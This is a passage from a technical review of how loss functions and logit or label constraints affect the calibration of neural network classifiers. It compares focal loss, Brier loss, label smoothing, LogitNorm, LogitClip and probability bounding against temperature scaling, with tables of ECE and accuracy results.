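| Loss | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 50.07 | 10.98 | 61 |
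| Brier loss | 49.30 | 14.26 | 64 |
| Cross-entropy | 50.35 | 15.14 | 65 |
| MAE | 49.97 | 17.65 | 68 |
| GCE | 48.10 | 19.72 | 68 |

By this estimate, networks trained with MAE and GCE are about equally confident, and the GCE networks have the higher ECE because they make more mistakes. GCE had the lowest accuracy of the five losses in every row of the ECE table. On CIFAR-10 and the smaller Mini-ImageNet set, the GCE networks' estimated confidence was slightly below that of the MAE networks.

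### What explains the order

The slope of the loss near p = 1 accounts for much of the ranking. The one-parameter model of the margin predicted that confidence would grow slowest with focal loss, then the Brier loss, then the other three. The ECE figures match that pattern. With weight decay, the model also predicted slightly higher confidence for MAE than for cross-entropy.

The best reports under uncertainty show the same pattern, being too cautious for focal loss and overconfident for GCE and MAE. This should hardly matter when each image has one label, because every loss in the table is then lowest at p = 1. But Zhan and colleagues used extra training images made with MixUp, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Both methods mix the labels in the same proportions as the images.

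A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat thus has an uncertain label by design. The usual way to train on it is to add 0.7 times the loss for "dog" and 0.3 times the loss for "cat". This is exactly the expected loss from the earlier example of the blurred photographs, so the network learns to report about 0.58 under focal loss, 0.7 under cross-entropy and the Brier loss, 0.94 under GCE and 1 under MAE. If these habits carry over to ordinary test images, they would produce much of the observed order. (If one instead measures MAE directly against the mixed label, its best report is 0.7.)

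Mixed labels may also explain why cross-entropy and the Brier loss gave such similar results. These two proper losses differ mainly in how strongly they push p upward when it is already near 1. With a mixed label, both losses are lowest at a probability below 1, so the push stops at finite logits. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues with full training sets, the Brier loss had an advantage over cross-entropy of 11 to 16 points on CIFAR-100, compared with less than one point here. The training sets also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

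The MAE results deserve some caution. In the studies described earlier, standard MAE never reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with all 50,000 training images. Zhan and colleagues report 49.97% with a tenth of the images. MixUp and the other settings might account for the difference, but it is large, and MAE's low accuracy on CIFAR-100 is well established.

### Zhan and colleagues' own loss

Zhan and colleagues ran their experiments to test a new loss, generative cross-entropy (GenCE). It divides p by the total probability that the network gives to the same class across all the images in the batch, and takes −log of the result. GenCE is unbounded because it grows without limit as p approaches zero, provided other images keep the total from approaching zero too. They prove that it is strictly proper under a mild condition on the data.

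GenCE had a lower ECE than all five standard losses in every row except CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, where its ECE was 6.82% and focal loss's was 4.48%. Its ECE was 10.25% with 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and 13.24% with 5,000 Mini-ImageNet images, the latter almost 10 percentage points below cross-entropy. GenCE also gave the highest accuracy throughout.

They attribute the better calibration to dividing p by the batch total. If the network raises its probability for "dog" by the same factor on every image, p and the batch total rise by that factor, and the loss doesn't change. That is correct, but confidence usually grows through larger logits, which raise the probability of "dog" on photographs of dogs and lower it on the rest. In a batch with equal numbers of every class, this reduces GenCE just as it reduces cross-entropy. Over a whole training set, GenCE, like cross-entropy, is lowest when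 every p is 1.

GenCE and cross-entropy behave differently when some classes are missing from a batch. Suppose the network moves 10% of the probability from each class in the batch to the missing classes. Each p and each batch total shrink by the same factor, so GenCE stays the same, while cross-entropy rises by 0.105. In batches of 100 images, practically every class is present if there are ten classes, but about 36 are typically missing if there are 100, so GenCE penalises caution less.

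The estimated confidences fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, estimated confidence (accuracy plus ECE) is almost the same for GenCE as for cross-entropy (92.0% and 91.9% with 5,000 images, 87.3% for both with 2,000), so GenCE's lower ECE there comes from making fewer mistakes. On the two datasets with 100 classes, GenCE's estimated confidence is 3.5 to 8 points lower than that of cross-entropy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by training on batches that contain every class.

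### Does the difference survive temperature scaling?

Mukhoti and colleagues compared losses on larger training sets. They trained four network designs on each of the CIFAR datasets, one on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and one on each of two text datasets. The table gives each network's ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, with an arrow between the two values. Focal loss uses γ = 3, the best fixed value on the validation data.

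| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 6.52 → 3.64 | 5.13 → 1.97 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 → 4.27 | 5.17 → 2.29 | 4.15 → 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 1.82 → 1.08 | 1.48 → 1.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 | 4.44 → 4.13 | 1.87 → 1.87 |
| Newsgroup posts | 17.92 → 2.39 | 13.58 → 3.22 | 8.67 → 3.51 |
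| Film reviews, two classes | 7.37 → 2.62 | 9.01 → 2.79 | 16.05 → 1.78 |
| Mean of all 11 comparisons | 11.8 → 2.7 | 5.3 → 2.6 | 4.8 → 1.9 |

Before temperature scaling, the Brier loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 comparisons. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE in seven. Most of the Brier loss's advantage therefore comes from the overall size of the logits, which temperature scaling corrects with a single number. The fitted temperatures also show this, since on the CIFAR datasets they were 2.1 to 2.8 for cross-entropy and 1.0 to 1.2 for the Brier loss. The Brier loss had a slightly higher error rate in eight of the 11 comparisons. The largest gap was on Tiny-ImageNet, where the error rate was 53.2% with the Brier loss and 49.8% with cross-entropy.

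The Brier loss is bounded and strictly proper, but networks trained with it on the two text datasets were clearly overconfident, with best temperatures of 2.3 and 2.5. On the film reviews, they were more overconfident than networks trained with cross-entropy, whose best temperature was 1.8.

Focal loss keeps some of its advantage after temperature scaling. Its ECE was then lower than that of cross-entropy in eight of the 11 comparisons, though several of the differences are too small to matter. Focal loss can also overcorrect for overconfidence. On the film reviews, the network was underconfident, as one would expect from focal loss with only two classes. Its ECE before scaling was 16.05%, the worst of the three losses, and the best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the logits. For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, confidence intervals distinguished the best variant of focal loss from most of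 the other losses, but not from the Brier loss.

Mukhoti and colleagues object to relying on temperature scaling because a high temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with cross-entropy and then scaled gave fewer highly confident predictions than networks trained with focal loss. ECE doesn't capture this difference, since a network can be well calibrated without ever being very confident. The difference matters to someone who wants to act automatically on predictions with, say, more than 99% confidence and send the rest to a person.

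### Socrates loss

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also object that engineers who adapt an already trained network to a new task, as many do, inherit no benefit from temperature scaling, because it changes only the network's outputs and not its weights. Their alternative, Socrates loss, adds a class called "unknown". It applies a focal factor to −log p, adds a penalty when some wrong class gets more probability than "unknown", and gradually replaces each label with a running average of the network's own predictions. The loss is unbounded because it still contains −log p.

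They trained each network for 300 epochs and averaged five runs. The table gives ECE in per cent, with accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Brier loss | Focal loss | Socrates loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.09 (88.5) | 4.67 (88.5) | 7.21 (87.7) | 6.27 (88.3) | 4.39 (88.4) |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 7.28 (78.3) | 2.26 (78.4) | 3.08 (78.3) | 0.83 (72.2) | 0.81 (77.7) |
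| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.17 (72.1) | 3.03 (72.1) | 6.47 (53.9) | 7.48 (71.9) | 3.45 (71.3) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.17 (77.8) | 2.90 (77.6) | 4.33 (74.3) | 6.49 (76.6) | 2.86 (77.4) |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 16.42 (49.0) | 1.83 (48.4) | 2.09 (42.9) | 8.87 (48.3) | 4.10 (49.1) |

In every row, the Brier loss again gives a lower ECE than plain cross-entropy but a higher ECE than cross-entropy with temperature scaling. It also reduces accuracy on CIFAR-100, by as much as 18 points with VGG-16, an older 16-layer design. Slow early learning may be the reason, since training with 100 classes starts at low probabilities, where the Brier loss is nearly flat. Mukhoti and colleagues found much smaller drops in accuracy on the same dataset with more modern designs.

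Networks trained with Socrates loss are much better calibrated than those trained with plain cross-entropy, although on SVHN their ECE was higher (2.49% against 1.58%). They are about as well calibrated as networks trained with scaled cross-entropy. The clearest exceptions to this similarity are Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, where Socrates loss gives better calibration, and the vision transformer, where scaled cross-entropy gives better calibration. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.)

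Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of networks trained with Socrates loss. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 3.45% to 9.41%. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being designed to correct overconfidence. But it can also correct underconfidence, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues used such a temperature to cut the ECE on film reviews from 16.05% to 1.78%. The way the temperature was fitted seems a likelier cause. A temperature of 1 would have left the network's predictions unchanged, so choosing the temperature for low ECE on similar data should rarely raise the ECE this much.

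### Two ways of reading the square loss

The square loss on raw outputs has no maximum, and studies disagree about whether it improves calibration. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that it does. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had an ECE of 2.8% when trained with cross-entropy and 0.97% when trained with the square loss. On CIFAR-100, a 50-layer network had 9.4% with cross-entropy and 6.8% with the square loss. The two losses gave accuracies within one point of each other on both datasets, and each figure is an average of five runs.

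This result may be consistent with the severe underconfidence that Morosini and colleagues found with the square loss, because the two studies calculated probabilities differently. Morosini and colleagues applied softmax to outputs trained without it, while Hu and colleagues used a linear formula. With two classes coded as 1 and −1, the output f that minimises the expected square loss is 2η − 1, where η is the true probability of the class coded as 1. The estimate of η is therefore (f + 1)/2. For example, if η is 0.7, the best output is 0.4, and the formula gives 0.7.

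For K classes they use simplex coding, which represents the classes by K vectors of length 1 that are as far apart as possible. The inner product of any two different vectors is −1/(K − 1). If f is the network's output vector and vₖ the code of class k, the estimated probability is

((K − 1) × (f · vₖ) + 1) / K.

This formula gives 1 if f equals vₖ and 0 if f equals the code of another class. The square loss rewards truthful probabilities when combined with this formula, but not when combined with softmax. For example, if a network's two one-hot outputs are 0.7 and 0.3 and these are already the right probabilities, softmax would turn 0.7 into 0.60. Whether the square loss is proper therefore depends on how the outputs are converted to probabilities. However, the linear formula gives "probabilities" above 1 or below 0 when outputs overshoot their targets.

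Hu and colleagues also prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained with the square loss and a penalty on large weights, recovers the true probabilities as the number of training examples, n, grows. The largest error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(4d − 2)), where d is the dimension of the inputs. This guarantee is weak in practice, because with only ten dimensions the exponent is −1/38, and halving this bound on the error takes 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, times as many examples.

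They argue that cross-entropy can't have such a guarantee, because its best logit, log(η/(1 − η)), is infinite when the true class probability η is 0 or 1. A network whose logit can't exceed C can't give a probability above e^C/(1 + e^C). But this limit is 0.99995 for C = 10, so the resulting error is negligible. The limit also makes the network underconfident, so it doesn't explain why real networks are overconfident.

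### Squentropy

A larger set of results shows how much the reading matters. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, compared cross-entropy, the square loss and a mixture of the two, which they call squentropy, on 32 language, speech and image tasks where ECE could be computed. They trained with the square loss on raw outputs but applied softmax to get the probabilities. Here is a selection, with ECE in per cent:

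| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Square loss | Squentropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 1.6 | 75.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 17.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 subset, wide ResNet | 40.3 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC), BERT | 13.1 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| Librispeech audio, recurrent network | 2.7 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 5.6 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

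In the full set, the square loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in only six of the 32 tasks. Its reported ECE of 75.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, is almost entirely due to softmax. The network was right 97.7% of the time, but softmax limits its confidence to about 23.2% when the outputs match their targets, a difference of 74.5 points.

For some tasks, Hui, Belkin and Wright raised the target for the correct class, which changes the confidence that softmax returns. With 100 classes, a target of 1 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.03, and a target of 10 to 0.995. With a target of 10 on CIFAR-100, the square loss was better calibrated than cross-entropy. So with softmax, the calibration of the square loss depends largely on the target that the engineer picks.

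Squentropy avoids this choice. It adds to cross-entropy the average squared logit of the wrong classes, which keeps those logits close to zero. The correct class's logit can still grow without limit, and so can the loss. Hui and colleagues report that squentropy had the lowest ECE of the three losses in 26 of the 32 tasks, with training settings mostly taken from cross-entropy. They also tested it on 121 small tabular datasets with a three-layer network. Squentropy had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on 83 of them and a higher accuracy on 94.

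Many of these tabular datasets are so small that chance alone produces a substantial ECE. But this upward bias is larger for moderate confidences than for extreme ones, so it should raise ECE more for squentropy, which lowers confidence. A count as lopsided as 83 to 38 would also be very unlikely if the two losses were equally good.

Hui and colleagues suggest that the squared term acts as a regulariser, meaning that it holds back the growth of the weights. In three of their networks, the last layer's weights stayed much smaller with squentropy than with cross-entropy throughout training. The squared term also changes the best report. With two classes and a true probability of 0.7, setting the slopes of the expected loss in the two logits to zero gives

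p − 0.7 + 0.6f₁ = 0 and 0.7 − p + 1.4f₂ = 0,

where f₁ and f₂ are the logits and p is the softmax probability of the likelier class. The solution is p ≈ 0.57, almost the same as the 0.58 of focal loss with γ = 2. Squentropy is thus improper in the cautious direction. Its good results on test data fit Komisarenko and Kull's explanation for focal loss, that such caution offsets overconfidence on new data. All the squentropy figures are for networks without temperature scaling, so they don't show how much of the advantage a single number could reproduce.

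### Network design, data and training settings

Calibration depends on more than the choice of loss. Three of the studies trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53%, Mukhoti and colleagues 19.05%, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues 10.17%. The last two networks were almost equally accurate, at 77.3% and 77.8%. Ordinary differences in training settings can therefore nearly double the ECE even when the design, dataset and loss are the same, so losses can be reliably compared only within a single study.

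Within one study, changing the loss can affect calibration more than changing the network. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, ECE ranged from 15.3% to 21.0% across four network designs trained with cross-entropy, and from 4.3% to 7.9% across the same designs trained with the Brier loss. After temperature scaling, the cross-entropy range (2.9% to 4.4%) fell within the Brier range (2.3% to 4.7%).

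Some networks trained with cross-entropy aren't overconfident. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Matthias Minderer and others as evidence that modern networks may be underconfident, or overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, depending on their architecture. For example, a vision transformer that Hui and colleagues trained with cross-entropy reached 99.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ECE of 3.8%. Its error rate was 0.8%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.8 points of the ECE, and at least 3 points must come from underconfidence. It isn't clear whether the architecture, earlier training on other images or the training settings caused the underconfidence. Squentropy halved this network's ECE to 1.9%, so it doesn't always improve calibration by lowering confidence.

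More training data also seems to narrow the calibration gaps between losses. On CIFAR-100, squentropy had an ECE 7 points lower than cross-entropy with the full training set and 21.5 points lower with a subset. On the much larger ImageNet, the ECEs of the three losses differed by at most 2.3 points for each network, and cross-entropy was the best calibrated with EfficientNet. These results come from different tasks and networks, but they are consistent with Błasiok and colleagues' suggestion that poor calibration is mainly a problem of networks that memorise small datasets.

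## What do limits on the network's outputs or training targets achieve?

Training with cross-entropy keeps raising the network's confidence because the loss has its minimum at infinite logits. An engineer can limit this confidence without replacing the loss. Label smoothing changes the labels so that the minimum lies at finite logits. Clipping and normalisation limit the logits. Probability bounding limits the finished network's probabilities without changing its training.

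### Cross-entropy on bounded logits

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between the correct class's logit and the others. If every logit lies between −c and c, no difference exceeds 2c, so with K classes

log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2c)) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)e^(2c)).

Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, prove this and conclude that cross-entropy on limited logits is a bounded loss. The limit also keeps the loss above zero and caps confidence. With ten classes:

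| Every logit within | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| ±3 | 0.02 | 8.2 | 0.98 |
| ±10 | 0.00000002 | 22.2 | 0.99999998 |

A limit on the logits that is loose enough not to restrict confidence still allows very large losses. The right limit also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and logits within ±3, confidence can't exceed 0.29.

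Like a minimum softmax probability, limits on the logits leave the truth as the best report wherever the network can output it.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share α of each label's weight and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for a photograph of a dog is 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each other class. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, note that the technique is so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it.

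Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so its lowest point is where the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e to the power of the difference between their logits. The best gap between the labelled class and each other class is therefore

log(0.91 / 0.01) = log 91 ≈ 4.5.

In general it is log(1 + K(1 − α)/α), which for α = 0.1 is 6.8 with 100 classes and 9.1 with 1,000. If all nine gaps equal m, the loss on the dog photograph is

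log(1 + 9e^(−m)) + 0.09m.

The loss is 0.98 at m = 2, 0.50 at its minimum and 1.80 at m = 20. Label smoothing thus penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. Like the square loss on raw outputs, it stops the logits from growing, although it is unbounded in both directions.

Label smoothing affects calibration by changing the best report. For a class with true probability η, the best report is (1 − α)η + α/K, which is 0.68 for two classes with η = 0.7 and α = 0.1. Every report moves a little towards equal probabilities, so label smoothing is improper in the cautious direction. As with focal loss, this caution may be smaller or larger than the overconfidence it offsets. A ten-class network that reports 0.91 is underconfident by eight points if it is right 99% of the time, but still overconfident by six if it is right 85% of the time.

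Liu and colleagues treat label smoothing and focal loss as cross-entropy plus a penalty that pulls all the logit gaps towards zero. On its own, such a penalty would make every class equally likely. They describe a margin-based version that penalises only the part of a gap beyond a chosen margin m:

cross-entropy + λ × Σ max(0, largest logit − logit of class j − m).

With ten classes and m = 6, any λ above about 0.0024 stops the gaps at 6 on a correctly classified training image, because the cross-entropy gradient on each gap has fallen to about 0.0024 by then. Confidence then stops at 0.98, and gaps smaller than 6 carry no penalty. Because some classes are harder than others, Liu and colleagues also give each class its own λ, which they adjust on validation data. They report better accuracy and calibration on ImageNet than with the other training losses they compared.

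### Information lost from the logits

Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, although some dogs look much more like cats than other dogs do. Suppose the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by 4.5, the gap that minimises the smoothed loss. Raising the logit for "cat" by 1 then adds 0.007 to that loss. With plain cross-entropy and gaps of 14, the same change adds about a millionth. Late in training, label smoothing therefore weakly but steadily erases information about which wrong classes an image resembles, whereas plain cross-entropy hardly penalises the network for keeping it.

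Xia and colleagues found a different kind of damage, to the ranking of predictions by confidence. They studied selective classification, in which a system accepts only predictions with confidence above a threshold and passes the rest to, say, a human expert. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes. For each architecture, they varied only α, and they avoided MixUp and CutMix because these also alter the labels.

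When the system accepted every prediction, label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate. As the threshold for accepting predictions rose, label smoothing soon did worse than plain cross-entropy, and a larger α widened the gap. When the system could tolerate only 1% errors on ImageNet, it could accept almost none of the predictions from networks trained with label smoothing. In one street scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the one trained with smoothing was highly confident in that prediction.

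This is surprising at first, because the best report rises with the true probability and so keeps the ranking intact. But real networks don't reach the best report on every input. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to the gradient, which for each logit is the softmax probability minus the target. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing lowers the labelled class's target by 0.09 and raises the others by 0.01. If the network's top class is wrong with probability e, smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down by an average of

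0.09(1 − e) − 0.01e = 0.1 × (0.9 − e).

Label smoothing's push against confidence is 0.09 for a prediction that is certain to be right and 0.04 for one that is wrong half the time, so it is strongest where confidence is justified. Label smoothing can therefore lower a network's ECE while making the network worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Dividing each logit vector by its length after training repairs most of this damage. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) describes a version that first subtracts the average logit, then divides by a constant and a generalised length with an adjustable exponent, and notes that this amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. According to Xia and colleagues, the method works because it lowers confidence more when the top logit is larger, which offsets the uneven push from label smoothing.

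### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues' method, LogitNorm, normalises the logits during training. It divides the logit vector f by its length and by a temperature τ before computing cross-entropy, so the loss uses f/(τ‖f‖), whose length is always 1/τ.

The highest possible confidence follows from the geometry. For a given length, p is largest when the correct class has a positive logit u and the other K − 1 classes share the same negative logit −v. We then need the largest gap u + v for which u² + (K − 1)v² = 1/τ². It is

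(1/τ) × √(K/(K − 1)).

With ten classes and τ = 1, the gap is 1.054 and the highest confidence is e^1.054/(e^1.054 + 9) ≈ 0.24. With τ = 0.04, the value Wei and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the gap is 26.4 and confidence can come within about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1. (They give a lower limit of 0.80 on the loss at τ = 1, which would allow a confidence of 0.45. That limit is correct but out of reach, since it needs logits of 1 and −1, whose length is 3.2. The lowest loss possible is 1.42.)

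At τ = 0.04, LogitNorm hardly restricts the probabilities. It also doesn't force the network to be confident, because adding the same number to every logit changes the length of the logit vector but not the softmax probabilities. For example, ten logits of 7.9 form a vector of length 25 and give every class a probability of 0.1.

With logit normalization, doubling the raw logits doesn't change the loss, so training can't lower the loss by lengthening them, and weight decay tends to shrink them. Wei and colleagues report an average logit length of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 12.8 for plain cross-entropy. Accuracy was almost the same with both losses.

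They compute test confidence from the raw logits, without dividing by τ and the length, and this makes the network look extremely underconfident. ECE in per cent, before and after temperature scaling, was:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.20 → 0.66 | 66.95 → 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.69 → 2.18 | 70.45 → 1.67 |

With ten classes and logits of length 1.5, confidence can't exceed 0.35, although the network is right about 95% of the time, so an ECE near 67% is expected. That figure reveals little about the network, because the loss doesn't favour any particular logit length. The outputs need temperature scaling before they can be read as probabilities. After scaling, LogitNorm is slightly better calibrated, but the margins are small enough that chance may matter.

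### Normalisation or a small temperature?

Wei and colleagues attribute LogitNorm's benefit to the normalisation, which separates the length of the logits from their direction. Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, believe that the benefit comes from the small τ, which makes LogitNorm behave like a margin loss. A margin loss has zero gradient for an example once the correct class's score exceeds the others by a set amount. Spratling and Schütt propose a margin loss themselves, so they have a reason to favour this explanation.

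The slopes support their description of what a small τ does. Take ten classes and let the correct class lead all the others by the same gap after normalisation but before division by τ. The largest possible gap is 1.05. The table gives 1 − p, which measures how strongly cross-entropy still pulls on the example:

| Gap | τ = 1 | τ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
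| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.0004 |
| 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.00000000003 |

At τ = 1, training keeps pulling every example towards the one ideal direction, but at τ = 0.04 an example has almost no effect on training once the gap reaches about 0.3. As τ approaches zero, τ times the loss approaches the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class leads the correct one, or zero if none does. This limit is a margin loss with a required margin of zero.

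But the small τ has this effect only because the normalisation fixes the scale. Without normalisation, a network could cancel the division by 0.04 by making its last-layer weights 25 times smaller. Spratling and Schütt tried cross-entropy with an equally small τ and no normalisation, but the network failed to train, so that experiment can't show what a small τ achieves alone.

Wei and colleagues' experiments show that both the normalisation and the small τ matter. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as τ grew, which they attribute to the higher minimum loss making training difficult. A plain penalty on the length of the logits also shortened them to about 2, but made detection worse than with ordinary cross-entropy, so the benefit doesn't come from short logits. LogitNorm probably works as a margin loss on the direction of the logits, which requires both the normalisation and the small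 τ. A direct test would be to train with an ordinary margin loss on normalised logits and see whether it does as well.

### Clipping logits against wrong labels

LogitClip, the method in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, shortens a logit vector only if it is longer than a threshold. The aim is to stop a network from memorising wrong labels. Wei and colleagues prove that under uniform noise at rate η, the classifier with the lowest clipped loss on noisy labels has a clean loss that exceeds the best possible by at most

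ηK/((1 − η)K − 1) × A,

where A is the difference between the highest and lowest values the clipped loss can take. No two classifiers can differ by more than A anyway. With ten classes, the guarantee is 29% of A at 20% noise and stops saying anything at 45%. A lower threshold tightens it mainly by squeezing the whole loss into a narrower range.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent without and with clipping, for a wide ResNet and five runs:

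| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | MAE | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 70.9 → 84.4 | 75.7 → 86.1 | 85.5 → 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 78.3 → 86.9 | 56.7 → 83.7 | 79.4 → 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10, human mistakes | 72.9 → 82.1 | 53.3 → 82.8 | 81.4 → 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 47.1 → 63.2 | not reported | 9.1 → 62.1 |

Clipping makes cross-entropy about as robust as GCE, and with clipping the choice of loss hardly matters. Wei and colleagues explain the gains by the bound that clipping puts on the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAE and GCE are bounded already and MAE gains up to 30 points. (The 9.1% for GCE on CIFAR-100 is a failure to train. Wang and colleagues got 58.0% with GCE at 40% noise, so this particular gain probably owes a lot to the training settings.)

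A better explanation may be that clipping the logits keeps p away from both 0 and 1. With ten classes and a logit vector of length 2, p stays between about 0.01 and 0.48. Hard examples therefore can't reach the region near p = 0 where MAE and GCE are almost flat, and correctly labelled examples can't reach the region near p = 1 where their gradients vanish. The gradients from correctly labelled examples continue to oppose any change that turns the logits towards a wrong label.

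LogitClip is also similar to LogitNorm in these experiments, because it rescales vectors longer than τ to length 1/τ instead of cutting them to length τ. At τ = 0.5, for example, both methods give every vector longer than 0.5 a length of 2. On noisy CIFAR-10, LogitNorm came within half a point of LogitClip at 50% uniform noise and within about two points on human mistakes, but was five points behind on asymmetric noise.

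Clipping each logit separately also bounds the loss but worked less well. A logit beyond its limit no longer receives a gradient, and clipping logits individually can change which class has the highest score. If the limit on the logit vector's length is too tight, the network underfits even clean data.

### Probability bounding after training

Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Bounding*, limit the probabilities of a network that has already been trained. They start from the fact that softmax solves an optimisation problem. Among all lists of probabilities r, it picks the one that maximises

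Σ gᵢrᵢ − Σ rᵢ log rᵢ,

where gᵢ is the logit of class i. The first sum rewards putting probability on classes with large logits, and the second rewards spreading it out. The box-constrained softmax solves the same problem with the added condition that every rᵢ lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b.

The solution sets some classes' probabilities to a limit and divides the remaining probability among the other classes in proportion to e^(gᵢ). With an upper limit of 0.6, for example, probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.6, 0.29 and 0.11. Atarashi and colleagues give an exact algorithm that runs quickly even with many classes, because its main step is sorting them.

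The limits a and b are chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. With two classes, sufficiently loose limits provably never increase the true calibration error if the network is overconfident throughout some range of high probabilities and underconfident throughout some range of low ones. The limits can only lower the top probability, so they can't correct underconfidence in the top class.

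The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over ten runs with 15 bins:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Bounding | Temperature scaling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.51 | 8.56 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 7.84 | 5.98 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Newsgroup posts, convolutional network | 28.95 | 12.04 | 6.23 | 5.75 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 5.60 | 5.60 | 3.77 | 3.75 |

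Bounding alone is much less effective than temperature scaling, and it did not help the vision transformer, which was slightly underconfident. Adding it to temperature scaling lowered ECE on every dataset, but the reduction clearly exceeded the standard errors only on Tiny-ImageNet. Temperature scaling rescales all the logits and removes far more overconfidence, so overconfidence in these networks evidently extends beyond the few extreme probabilities that a cap could limit.

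A variant that learns a separate weight for each class had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 (1.18%) and the newsgroup posts (5.03%), but on ImageNet its ECE was 7.69%, higher than with no correction. Clipping the logits at fixed limits after training is simpler than bounding the probabilities, but Atarashi and colleagues found it less reliable.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

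| Method | Applied | Numbers to choose | Can the predicted class change? | Ranking of inputs by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | after training | T | no | can change with three or more classes |
| Probability bounding | after training | a and b | only through ties | ties at the upper limit |
| Label smoothing | in training | α | yes | worse for right against wrong answers |
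| LogitNorm | in training | τ | yes | can change |
| LogitClip | in training | τ | yes | can change |

Temperature scaling and probability bounding need labelled held-out data, between 1,132 and 10,000 examples in the experiments by Atarashi and colleagues, but they take little computation and work on any trained network. The three training methods add almost no computation to a training step, but trying another setting means training the network again. They don't necessarily need less data. Wei and colleagues tuned LogitClip on 5,000 held-out images with noisy labels. They chose τ for LogitNorm using images of random noise, which need no labels, but LogitNorm then needs labelled data to set its temperature.

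Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes for one input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose there are ten classes. On one image, the top logit is 2 above the second and far above the other eight. On another, it is 4.5 above all nine others. The confidences are 0.88 and 0.91. Dividing the logits by 2 changes them to 0.73 and 0.51, so the second image now has the lower confidence. This can't happen with two classes, because confidence depends only on the difference between their logits.

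Probability bounding affects the most confident predictions. With an upper limit of 0.9, predictions with confidences of 0.91 and 0.9999 both become 0.9. A system that acts automatically only on its most confident predictions can no longer distinguish between the two unless it also keeps the original logits.

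## Does cross-entropy cause confident answers on unfamiliar inputs?

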